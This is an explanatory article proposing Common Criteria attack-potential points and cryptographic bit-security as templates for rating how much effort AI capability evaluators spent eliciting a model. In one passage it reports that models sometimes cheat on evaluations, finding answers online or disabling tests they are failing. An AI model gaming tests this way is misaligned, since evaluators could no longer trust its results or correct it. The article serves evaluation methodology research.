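# Common Criteria attack potential and cryptographic work factor as models for rating AI elicitation effort

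## What an effort rating measures and why AI evaluators might want one

An effort rating grades how much work it takes to do something difficult. Computer security relies on such ratings because an attacker with enough time and money can break almost any product. A label of "secure" or "insecure" is therefore not much use to a buyer, who needs to know how much time and money an attack would take.

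There are two well-established ways to grade that effort. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for certifying products such as smart cards, laboratories give an attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the product that it requires. The sum is called the attack potential, and each level of certification sets how much a product must withstand. Cryptographers estimate a work factor, the amount of computation the best known attack on a cipher needs. They state it in bits, where n bits means about 2^n basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

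People who test AI models face a similar problem but have no agreed scale for effort. Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided. The report is good evidence if the testers worked at it for months with proper tools, but very weak evidence if they only typed in a few questions. A composite score, built like attack potential or a work factor, might let readers compare how hard testers tried in different evaluations.

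### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs them on The Last Ones, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use because tokens cost money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

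A bigger budget is the crudest way to get more out of a model. Evaluators also rewrite prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, wrap the model in an agent scaffold (software that feeds its output back to it and lets it take further steps), or fine-tune it (train it a little more). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation slightly more broadly. Its definition is unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities to whatever level the evaluation is about, which need not be the maximum. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, though, usually aim for the maximum.

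A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task with one combination of prompt, tools and budget might succeed with another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Elicitation is the attempt to get the model to "try" in this sense, and nobody can be sure that the attempt has worked.

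The gap can be large. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, one recent model had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens to spend. With 50 million tokens, the figure was around 4 hours. Nor was the missing effort exotic. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens, and that a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. (The expense comes from repeating such runs over many tasks.)

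AISI treats a score as only a lower bound if the success rate is still rising with budget when testing stops. A flat curve suggests that the score is close to the model's limit, but doesn't prove it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, using ten to a thousand times the usual budget on the five outside cybersecurity. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. They note that a plateau can reflect a real limit of the model or a limit of the setup, such as a cap on turns or poor handling of long contexts, and that testing several models in comparable ways does not guarantee that any of them is fully elicited.

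A score can also overstate what a model can do, and the lower-bound argument assumes this doesn't happen. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions used for the final score will inflate it. The International Network therefore recommends separate sets of questions for tuning and for the reported result, and describes the failure to keep them apart as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Models also cheat, for example by finding the answers online or disabling a test they are failing. The lower bound therefore holds only for genuine successes on fresh tasks.

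In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that a sound risk assessment depends on elicitation, without which evaluators may seriously underestimate both the models and what skilled or malicious users could get out of them. The paper cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from five to twenty times more training compute. It describes current practice as "part science, part craft", with inconsistent methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. To improve this, it provides a checklist covering baselines, pilot studies, prompt and scaffold design, and the reporting of negative results. The checklist makes experiments easier to reproduce, but it doesn't produce a quantity that teams could compare, and a count of hours or tokens is likely to miss the "craft" part.

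### Effort required, effort spent and effort available

"Effort" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to slide between them.

*Effort required* is the least effort known to be enough to break a product or demonstrate a capability. Attack potential and work factor both describe this. AISI has measured something similar for AI by plotting the fewest tokens any observed model had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Irregular, a security firm that worked with AISI on the March 2026 results, prefers cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Because this average includes failed attempts, it will generally be higher than the cost of the cheapest success.

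*Effort spent* is what an evaluator put in, whether or not they found anything. Time is one part of this. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires that evaluation teams have enough time to do the job competently, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

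*Effort available* is the effort the adversary of concern could put in. Under the same Code, developers must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Those people vary widely, and AISI distinguishes between their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, any of which could be the limiting factor.

A figure of 160 hours, which is one person working eight-hour days for the Code's 20 business days, could describe the effort required, spent or available. If it is the effort required to get a usable attack out of a model, a higher number is reassuring, though it can only fall as people find quicker routes. If it is the effort an evaluator spent, a higher number makes a report of finding nothing more believable but doesn't make the model safer. An evaluator who got the attack working at hour 12 would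 have shown that the effort required is at most 12 hours, even if testing continued to hour 160. If it is the effort available to a criminal group, a higher number means a greater threat, and testing the model won't change it.

A decision depends on comparing these quantities. Elsewhere, the Code describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. That definition covers people trying to break into the developer's systems, for instance to steal a model, so applying it to elicitation is a stretch. Ten people working for three months comes to about 4,800 hours, so an attack that requires 160 hours is well within their reach, and an evaluator who has found nothing after 160 hours has spent a thirtieth of the time such a group could. The Code calls for both evaluation time and parity with misusers, but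 its rules on model evaluation contain no method for checking whether the time is enough to achieve parity, so a rating would have to provide one.

ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, made an earlier attempt at this conversion in a 2024 protocol. The protocol treats elicitation as sufficient when another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results. It then adjusts the measured score upward to account for possible later gains, such as those from a further n months of elicitation effort. This is sensible, and it avoids counting hours for their own sake. But somebody has to judge what another team could do, and the size of the adjustment was based on what the protocol calls rough estimates.

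### What evaluators disclose

Published evaluations provide little of the information an effort rating needs. The broadest count comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers since 2022 that mention language models. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They obtained machine-readable full text for 4,766 of these. A language model read the papers, and two human coders checked a sample.

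The audit's main finding is that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted how many papers stated the settings that affect what a model can do. One of these is reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Among papers on models with such a mode, 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. Abstracts have little room for such details, but even in the full texts the share was only 21.2%. Prompting strategy was reported most often, at 71.9%, and tool use least often, at 5.6%. Only 1.18% of the full texts (36 of 3,052) reported every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those published in 2026. The date of the evaluation appeared in 18.4%, and without it a reader often can't tell which version of a product was tested.

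The full texts are not a random sample (medicine and education are over-represented), and Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that better-elicited models would have reversed any paper's conclusion. They also counted settings rather than effort, which is a bigger limitation here because a paper could state all of its settings and still be based on one afternoon's work.

Some developers of the largest models do better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had published about elicitation in dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are "Not Mentioned".

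Even the three good entries are hard to compare. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per problem on some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts on its cybersecurity tests. For machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but there is no reason to expect them to be equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into many short attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst in environments that keep their state from step to step. So even a correct total omits how the budget was split, which affects the result.

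Reporting standards are starting to cover elicitation settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risk, requires at minimum a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation, because outsiders can hardly verify that elicitation was complete. The International Network wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. AISI has called for disclosure of token, turn, time and cost limits, and noted in March 2026 that the practice was "not yet consistent". Readers could use such records to judge the effort behind each evaluation, but they would need a scale to compare two evaluations at a glance.

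### Kinds of scale

Scales differ in which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so an expert ranks above an apprentice, but subtracting one rank from the other is meaningless. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so 160 hours is twice 80.

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch AI Capabilities Index to measure how far tested models trailed the best available. The index behaves like an interval scale, so differences between scores can be compared. For example, the median paper's distance from the best model was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the index's makers set GPT-5 at 150 and warn that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, so it makes no sense to call a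 model with 150 points twice as capable as one with 75.

Labels can hide which kind of scale is in use. The ARC Evals protocol sorts tasks into levels, where level L covers tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 4 tasks therefore take sixteen times as long as level 2 tasks, not twice as long as the labels might suggest. Because the levels are logarithms of time, readers can convert them back into hours, which they can't do with a bare "low, medium, high".

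Some evidence suggests that a logarithmic scale suits elicitation effort. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and bits count doublings. That result covers one kind of effort in one field, and expertise or access to a model's internals may affect success quite differently. An ordinal score can show that one team tried harder than another, but the score must convert back into a quantity with a true zero to show whether an evaluator's 160 hours come close to an adversary's 4,800.

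## How the Common Criteria score an attack

The Common Criteria (2022) set out the rules for scoring attack potential in Annex B of the CEM, the standard's manual for evaluators. An evaluator who has found a working attack adds up its points from one table, then uses a second table to check whether the product can still receive the certificate its developer asked for.

The developer makes that request in a security target, a document that describes the product, what it must protect and which attackers it should withstand. (A protection profile does the same for a whole type of product.) The request includes a level from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, where AVA stands for vulnerability assessment and VAN for vulnerability analysis. At higher levels, the product must resist more capable attackers and the laboratory must search for weaknesses more thoroughly.

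The annex dates from November 2022. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects several cross-references in it but does not change the scoring tables. A certification authority can still impose a different table for a particular technology, as some have for smart cards.

### The five factors

The general table has these entries:

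| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (no number: the attack is not possible) |
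| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes to notice that a weakness may exist, develop a method and carry out the attack. After the first month, each additional month adds two or three points, up to a maximum of 19 for anything over six months. Unlike bits, the points are not logarithmic. Doubling the time from one week to two adds one point, while doubling it from two months to four adds six.

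The annex has no rule for counting time when people work in parallel. This would matter for a group like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, ten professionals working for several months. An attack that took them three months would score 10 points if measured in calendar time, but 19 if measured as thirty person-months. Calendar time seems the more natural reading, since the definition refers to the time an attacker takes and an "attacker" can be several people.

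Expertise means general skill in the field rather than knowledge of one product. A layman has none. A proficient attacker is familiar with the security behavior of this type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of an attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Adding more people does not by itself raise the score, so five proficient people still count as proficient and earn 3 points.

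The points for knowledge of the target depend on how closely the developer guards the information an attacker needs. Anyone can find public information, for example on the internet, so an attack that relies on a published design gets no points for knowing it. Developers share restricted information with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements, keep sensitive information within particular teams, and limit critical information to a few individuals who need it. An attack that depends on critical information gets 11 points for it, more than it would get for taking three months.

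The window of opportunity factor rates how much access to the product an attack needs, in time and in number of samples. Some attacks need long access, which makes detection more likely. Others destroy the device, so the attacker needs a supply of them. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred. An attack that needs at least a month of access or at least a hundred samples is "difficult". A rating of "none" rules the attack out, whatever its scores on the other factors. It applies, for example, when an attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week, or when guards patrol the site and would notice an intruder before the attack was finished. Evaluators can't use the patrols as a reason if the attacker could work remotely over a network.

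Standard equipment is easy to get, such as a debugger or a simple attack script from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build. The annex's examples include power-analysis tools, which help an attacker infer secrets from a chip's electricity consumption, and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Equipment is bespoke if it has to be specially made, its distribution is controlled, or it is very expensive. Equipment also counts as bespoke if separate steps of an attack need clearly different specialised test benches. If separate steps need different types of bespoke equipment, the attack gets the full 9 points.

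Evaluators may choose a value between two entries when a factor is close to a boundary. For example, twenty samples are too many for "easy" but far fewer than the hundred that would make an attack "difficult", so an evaluator could give 2 or 3 points instead of 4.

The factors can often substitute for one another. Suppose an expert could complete an attack in a week, while a proficient attacker would need two months. With every other factor at zero, the expert's route scores 7 and the proficient attacker's scores 10. Evaluators look for the minimum attack potential that would be enough, so the attack should score 7. But expertise and equipment tend to go together, because unskilled attackers can't do much with advanced tools. The annex notes an exception for easy-to-use tools distributed free on the internet. Once such a tool exists, an attack that used to need an expert may need only a layman,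 which lowers its score even though the product hasn't changed.

### From a sum to a verdict

A Common Criteria evaluator first lists attack scenarios for the product in its intended surroundings. For each scenario, the evaluator works out on paper whether the attack should succeed and how many points it would score. Where necessary, the evaluator checks this analysis with penetration tests, which are attempts to carry out the attacks. The evaluator then compares only the scenarios that defeated one of the product's security requirements with the following table.

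| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

The second column gives the potential an attacker needs to succeed, not the potential the product resists. If a High attack defeats a product, the product resists only attackers up to Moderate. The annex gives the example of a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 but is defeated by an attack worth 21 points. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers with High potential, and 21 points is within the High band, so the product fails, though it could still have met AVA_VAN.4.

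The annex does not break down the 21 points, but an attack would score 21 if it took an expert (6) two months (7) with specialised equipment (4), moderate access (4) and only public information (0). If the expert could finish within one month, the total would drop to 18 and the product would fail AVA_VAN.4 as well.

A single attack below the threshold fails a product, however many other attacks score above it. The largest possible total is 57, so "Beyond High" begins less than halfway up the scale. No single factor can bring an attack into the High band, because each contributes at most 19 points. An attack that takes a layman a year with ordinary tools, public information and unlimited access would score 19, and a product vulnerable to it could not get a certificate above AVA_VAN.3.

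The five levels have only four thresholds, because AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to Basic attackers. These two levels differ in how the evaluator searches for weaknesses.

A product can pass with a weakness that the evaluators know how to exploit, if exploiting it would take more attack potential than the product has to resist. The standard calls such a weakness "residual". For example, a product certified at AVA_VAN.3 could have a known weakness that takes 15 points to exploit, and a product certified at AVA_VAN.5 could have one that takes 25.

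Parts of a score are often estimates. The annex assumes that whoever identifies an attack produces a script, a step-by-step description of how to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. Evaluators may estimate what it would take to follow the script instead of following it themselves. If an experiment reveals only some bits of a secret key, they also have to consider how an attacker would obtain the rest, perhaps by trying every remaining possibility. Sometimes evaluators can show that an attack is realistic only by carrying it out in full, and they then score the resources they actually used.

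For each exploitable or residual vulnerability, the rules as corrected by the Common Criteria Maintenance Board require evaluators to report where the idea came from, which security requirement it defeats and whether an attacker could exploit it in the product's operating environment. They must also report the level and points for each of the five factors, so someone who disagrees with the total can see which factor to dispute. Few published AI evaluations give enough detail for readers to do this.

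The procedure scores attacks one at a time, but the annex says that several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than any one alone. Suppose an attack needs an expert (6), a month of work (4), specialised equipment (4) and critical design information (11). It scores 25, which is acceptable even at AVA_VAN.5. If a second flaw lets anyone download the design documents, the 11 points no longer count. The combined attack scores about 14, and the product fails both AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. An evaluator who scored the two flaws separately could miss this.

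The table also leaves out luck. An attack might take little effort but work only if something unlikely happens. Evaluators may depart from the calculated rating for that reason, but the annex has no formula for how far.

### Choosing the level to claim

Before the evaluation starts, whoever writes the security target or protection profile can also use the same table to describe the attackers that the product should withstand. The writer scores each type of attack that must not succeed, takes the highest total, and claims a level that covers it.

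A developer might be worried about two kinds of attacker. One is a proficient thief with a week to spend, easy access, public information and standard tools, for a total of 5. The other is a criminal group that includes an expert (6), has restricted documents (3), can spend a month (4), has easy access (1) and owns specialised equipment (4), for a total of 18. The higher total is in the Moderate band, so the developer should claim AVA_VAN.4, or AVA_VAN.5 for some margin. The author may also specify individual factors instead of a band, for example by assuming that attackers are experts with specialised equipment.

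The table puts the effort an attack requires and the effort an attacker has available on the same scale, so an evaluator can compare them. The equivalent for an AI model would be to score the lowest-effort known way of eliciting a capability and the resources of a likely misuser in the same points. The table does not separately record the effort a laboratory spends searching. If a laboratory searches for six months and then finds an attack that takes a day, the attack is scored as either a day's work or six months' work, depending on whether the search counts as part of finding it. If the laboratory finds nothing, there is no successful attack to score.

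The annex describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, and discusses motivation for several paragraphs, but the table assigns no points for it. This is partly because "motivation" can refer to several things. It can refer to how likely an attack is, but except at the extremes it is difficult to convert "highly motivated" into a probability. It can also refer to the value of whatever the product protects, which is largely subjective.

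A motivated attacker is also willing to commit more skill and money. This affects the score the author assigns to an expected attacker through the expertise, time and equipment entries. Giving motivation separate points would seem to count the same resources twice, though the annex doesn't make that argument. Separate points also wouldn't make sense in a score for the effort an attack requires, because that effort doesn't depend on how much the attacker wants to succeed. The annex does let a protection profile's author include an explicit measure of motivation, on the grounds that the author knows the product's surroundings better than others do.

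### A worked example

The annex's only full calculation is for a pass number, a short numeric password that people type at terminals to get into a network. The terminals are widely distributed, and there is no effective control over who uses them or for how long. Users choose their own numbers, which must have four to six digits, must not repeat a digit and must not be a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.

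The calculation assumes the worst case for the defender, a user who chooses only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit codes with no repeated digits. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026 permitted codes.

A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but its count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes therefore never triggers the lock and can make 60 guesses an hour. With 5,026 codes to try, the attacker finds the right one after 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. Trying every code takes about 84 hours.

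The Common Criteria text then gives the attack a total of 1, because a layman with easy access can do it "within days" using standard equipment and no knowledge of the product. The attack is "not rated" because 1 falls below Basic.

Neither statement agrees with the standard's tables. Forty-two hours is more than a day and less than a week, which is worth 1 point, and easy access is worth another, so the total should be 2. A strict evaluator would rate the access "moderate", which is worth 4 points and makes the total 5, because the standard defines "easy" as less than a day of access and this attacker needs almost two days at a terminal. An evaluator could argue that access is unlimited, since nobody controls the terminals, and this would lower the total to 1, but the text specifies easy access. The Basic band runs from 0 to 9, so there is no rating below it.

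Whether the total is 1, 2 or 5, the attack is in the lowest band and the product fails at every level. But even this model calculation, for a simple mechanism with a known number of codes, has three defensible totals. They differ because evaluators can classify the attacker's access in different ways, and the arithmetic on the codes can't settle which is right. Near a threshold, a difference of four points could change the verdict.

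The time also depends on which attacks the evaluator thinks of. At least as the text describes it, the lock applies to the terminal, so an attacker with ten terminals could expect to finish in about four hours and would get no points for time.

The 2025 errata do not change the example. They also leave a mistake in the guidance for AVA_VAN.4, which suggests calculating a score only if it is doubtful whether an attacker with less than Enhanced-Basic attack potential could succeed. That threshold is too low, because a product at AVA_VAN.4 has to resist attackers with up to Moderate attack potential. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board corrected a cross-reference in the same passage but did not change the threshold.

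### Where the numbers come from

The annex describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted to the technology and its surroundings. It reports no data to support them, and their history suggests they are a matter of convention.

European evaluators graded resistance to attack before the Common Criteria existed. According to *Common criteria for IT security evaluation*, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK led an effort to merge Europe's national criteria into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. Under ITSEC, evaluators judged whether a product was built correctly and, separately, whether its protections were effective. Part of judging effectiveness was assessing the "strength of mechanisms", meaning their ability to withstand direct attack. Guessing a password is a direct attack, since it can work even if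 the programmers made no mistakes. The Commission of the European Communities' *Information Technology Security Evaluation Manual (ITSEM)* (1992) documented the shared method for these evaluations.

Version 2.0 of the Common Criteria followed in May 1998, and ISO adopted it with minor changes in June 1999, according to the foreword of Common Criteria (1999). The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999) kept the European idea under the name "strength of function". Evaluators graded mechanisms that an attacker can beat by guessing as basic, medium or high. They assumed that the mechanism had no flaws and judged how much attack potential it would take to defeat it. A separate vulnerability analysis covered these mechanisms and the product's other defences, without assuming that any were free of flaws. The 2022 annex has no separate strength grade.

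In 1999, both kinds of analysis used the same points table. It had one column for identification, the work of discovering the weakness and developing an attack, and one for exploitation, the work of using it. The evaluator picked a value for each of the five factors in each column and added up all ten. The columns were separate because the effort needed for each can differ enormously. An expert might need months to discover a weakness that anyone can exploit once the method is on the internet, while another weakness might be common knowledge and still take huge resources to exploit.

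The columns also had different weights. An expert was worth 5 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, but more than a month of access was worth 4 for identification and 9 for exploitation. The 2022 table has a single column for the whole attack, so a reader can no longer tell from the total whether the attack is hard to find or hard to repeat.

The 1999 document contains the same pass-number example, with the same 5,026 codes and 42 hours, but the total there is 11. Identification scores nothing because the weakness is obvious. For exploitation, the 1999 table had no row between "less than a day" and "less than a month", so 42 hours earned 5 points for time and another 6 for access. A total of 11 was enough for the grade of basic. In 2022 the same mechanism, facing the same attack, scores 1 and fails everything. (The puzzling remark that a score of 1 is "not rated" may be left over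 from 1999, when totals under 10 had "no rating".)

The equipment levels have also changed. Hundreds of PCs linked over the internet counted as bespoke in 1999 and now count as specialised, and a protocol analyser, which records network traffic, has moved from specialised to standard. These changes are reasonable because such equipment has become easier to obtain, but an old score can be compared with a new one only if someone rescores the old attack with the new table.

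The stated aim of the 1999 point values was to give ratings consistent with the Common Criteria's existing evaluation levels, so the values were chosen to sort attacks into those levels. Values chosen this way can put attacks in a sensible order without measuring how much harder one attack is than another.

In 1999, neither the strength-of-function rating nor the vulnerability analysis covered cryptography. The document left any guidance on it to the national certification schemes.

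## How cryptographers state work factor in bits

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined a cipher's "work characteristic", W(N), as the average work, measured in something like man-hours, needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text.

Shannon's W(N) is the average work needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext. With only a few letters, many keys produce a plausible message and the codebreaker can't tell which is right. With somewhat more text only one key fits, though finding it may take enormous work. Further text reduces the work until W(N) levels off. Shannon considered a cipher good in practice if W(N) stayed high for as much text as people would send under one key, so that an enemy would either give up or finish too late for the information to be useful.

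Shannon also asked how a designer could be sure that every method of attack would take a lot of work, and offered two approaches. One is to study the methods open to a codebreaker in general terms and design against all of them. The other is to build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. Modern ciphers mostly follow the first approach, and public-key systems such as RSA follow the second. Neither approach has produced a proof that the systems in everyday use are hard to break.

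Today's cryptographers count basic operations instead of man-hours and take the logarithm, so 2^n operations for the best known attack become n bits of security. For a cipher with no weakness, the best attack is to try every key, so n is simply the length of the key. (Statisticians also use bits for the weight of evidence from a test, which is a different quantity.)

The "basic operation" varies between estimates. It may be one trial encryption, one processor clock cycle or one logic gate operation. AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, takes about 2^15 gate operations per trial, so the work of searching every 128-bit AES key can be stated as either 2^128 encryptions or 2^143 gate operations.

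### DES in days and dollars

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine to search them. Its roughly 1,800 custom chips together tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate a full search takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days, and the average search takes half that. In July 1998 the machine won a public codebreaking contest in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys.

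In 1998, a machine costing a quarter of a million dollars could search a 56-bit key space in at most nine days. The same search now costs less, but its work factor is still 56 bits. To convert bits into time or money, someone has to specify the machine.

Against a 128-bit key, the same machine would need 2^72 times as long, or about 10^20 years. Hardware a million times faster would offset only 20 bits of key length. The Common Criteria assign an attack 19 points for time whether it takes seven months or 10^20 years, whereas the bit scale has no upper limit.

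### One scale for different systems

Key length is a poor guide to strength in public-key cryptography because attackers have much faster methods than guessing the key. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the modulus, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. The best published factoring method for a large modulus on a conventional computer, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps, which grows far more slowly than the number of possible keys. For elliptic curves, another family of public-key systems, the standard attack takes about the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve has a work factor of about 128 bits.

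The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a table that lines these systems up. Barker (2020), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, the fifth revision of NIST's guidance, gives these equivalents:

| Security strength in bits | Symmetric cipher | RSA modulus in bits | Elliptic-curve key in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 |
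| 112 | Three-key Triple DES | 2,048 | 224–255 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more |

Raising strength from 128 to 256 bits requires an AES key twice as long but an RSA modulus five times as long. NIST (2025) published a draft sixth revision that adds the algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and the categories NIST uses to grade them.

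The rows are approximate. For a 3,072-bit modulus, the formula above gives about 2^139, while NIST lists 128 bits. That 11-bit difference is a factor of about 2,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which analysts have to estimate from real factoring runs on much smaller numbers. AES-128 and RSA-3072 are on the same row because their strengths are roughly comparable, and a difference of two or three bits between an RSA key and an AES key is not meaningful.

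### Time divided by the chance of success

The Common Criteria have no formula for an attack that takes little effort but only works with luck, but cryptographers do. In *Security levels in cryptography*, Galbraith gives a definition he considers folklore: a problem has λ-bit security if t/ε is at least 2^λ for every attacker, where t is the attacker's running time and ε is the probability of success.

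An attacker who tries 2^20 keys out of 2^128 and then stops has a 2^-108 chance of having found the right one. Dividing the work (2^20) by the chance of success (2^-108) gives 2^128, the same as for a full search, so giving up early doesn't make the cipher look weaker. By the same ratio, if an attack takes an hour and works on one system in a thousand, an attacker with many systems to choose from will spend about a thousand hours per success. The security firm Irregular prefers the same calculation, cost per success, for AI tests.

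The ratio works well when attackers are searching for something, such as a key, and can tell when they have found it, but badly when they only have to distinguish two cases, such as whether a string of digits is random or came from a generator. Random guessing is right half the time in the second kind of task, so cryptographers count only an attacker's margin over guessing, though two attackers with the same margin can pose very different threats.

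Suppose one attacker always gives an answer and is right 51% of the time. Another knows the answer for certain in 2% of cases and flips a coin in the rest, so it is also right 51% of the time. If the second attacker answers only when certain, it needs about 50 attempts to get an answer that is certainly right. The first can't tell which of its answers are right, so it has to repeat the attack thousands of times on the same case before the majority answer is much better than a guess.

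Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, changed the definition to separate these attackers. They let an attacker decline to answer, and they measure success by the fraction of the uncertainty about the secret that the attacker's output removes. For a yes-or-no secret, this is α(2β − 1)² up to a constant factor, where α is how often the attacker answers and β is how often those answers are right. The attacker who always answers gets 1 × 0.02² = 0.0004, and the one who answers only when certain gets 0.02 × 1² = 0.02. Dividing running time by these figures gives a work factor of 2,500 times the running time for the first attacker and 50 times for the second, whereas the older ratio gives 50 times for both.

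The change removed an awkward result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. For any generator with an n-bit seed, some very fast test can distinguish its output from true randomness with a margin of about 2^(-n/2). Under the older ratio, no generator could therefore have much more than n/2 bits of security, even if the only practical attack was to try all 2^n seeds. Squaring the margin raises the figure to about n, which fits Micciancio and Walter's aim that k-bit security should mean "as hard as searching a k-bit key space".

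Cryptographers have not settled what "n bits" should mean for a problem with two possible answers. Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024), proposes another definition, which also covers both kinds of problem but relates more directly to what an attacker would have to do.

### What a bit count leaves out

Three-key Triple DES encrypts with DES three times and has a 168-bit key, but NIST lists its strength as 112 bits because a meet-in-the-middle attack can break it in about 2^112 steps. In this attack, the attacker works forwards from the plain message and backwards from the encrypted one, and looks for a match. The attack also needs a table of 2^56 entries, which the 112-bit figure doesn't include. At 16 bytes per entry, the table takes up about an exabyte, enough to fill a million one-terabyte drives.

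The operation count also doesn't show whether many machines can share the work. Key search divides up perfectly, so twice as many chips finish in half the time. The number field sieve ends by solving a huge system of linear equations, which machines can't do together without constantly exchanging data. Quantum computers would be even worse at sharing a key search. One could in principle search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps, but a hundred working together would be only ten times faster.

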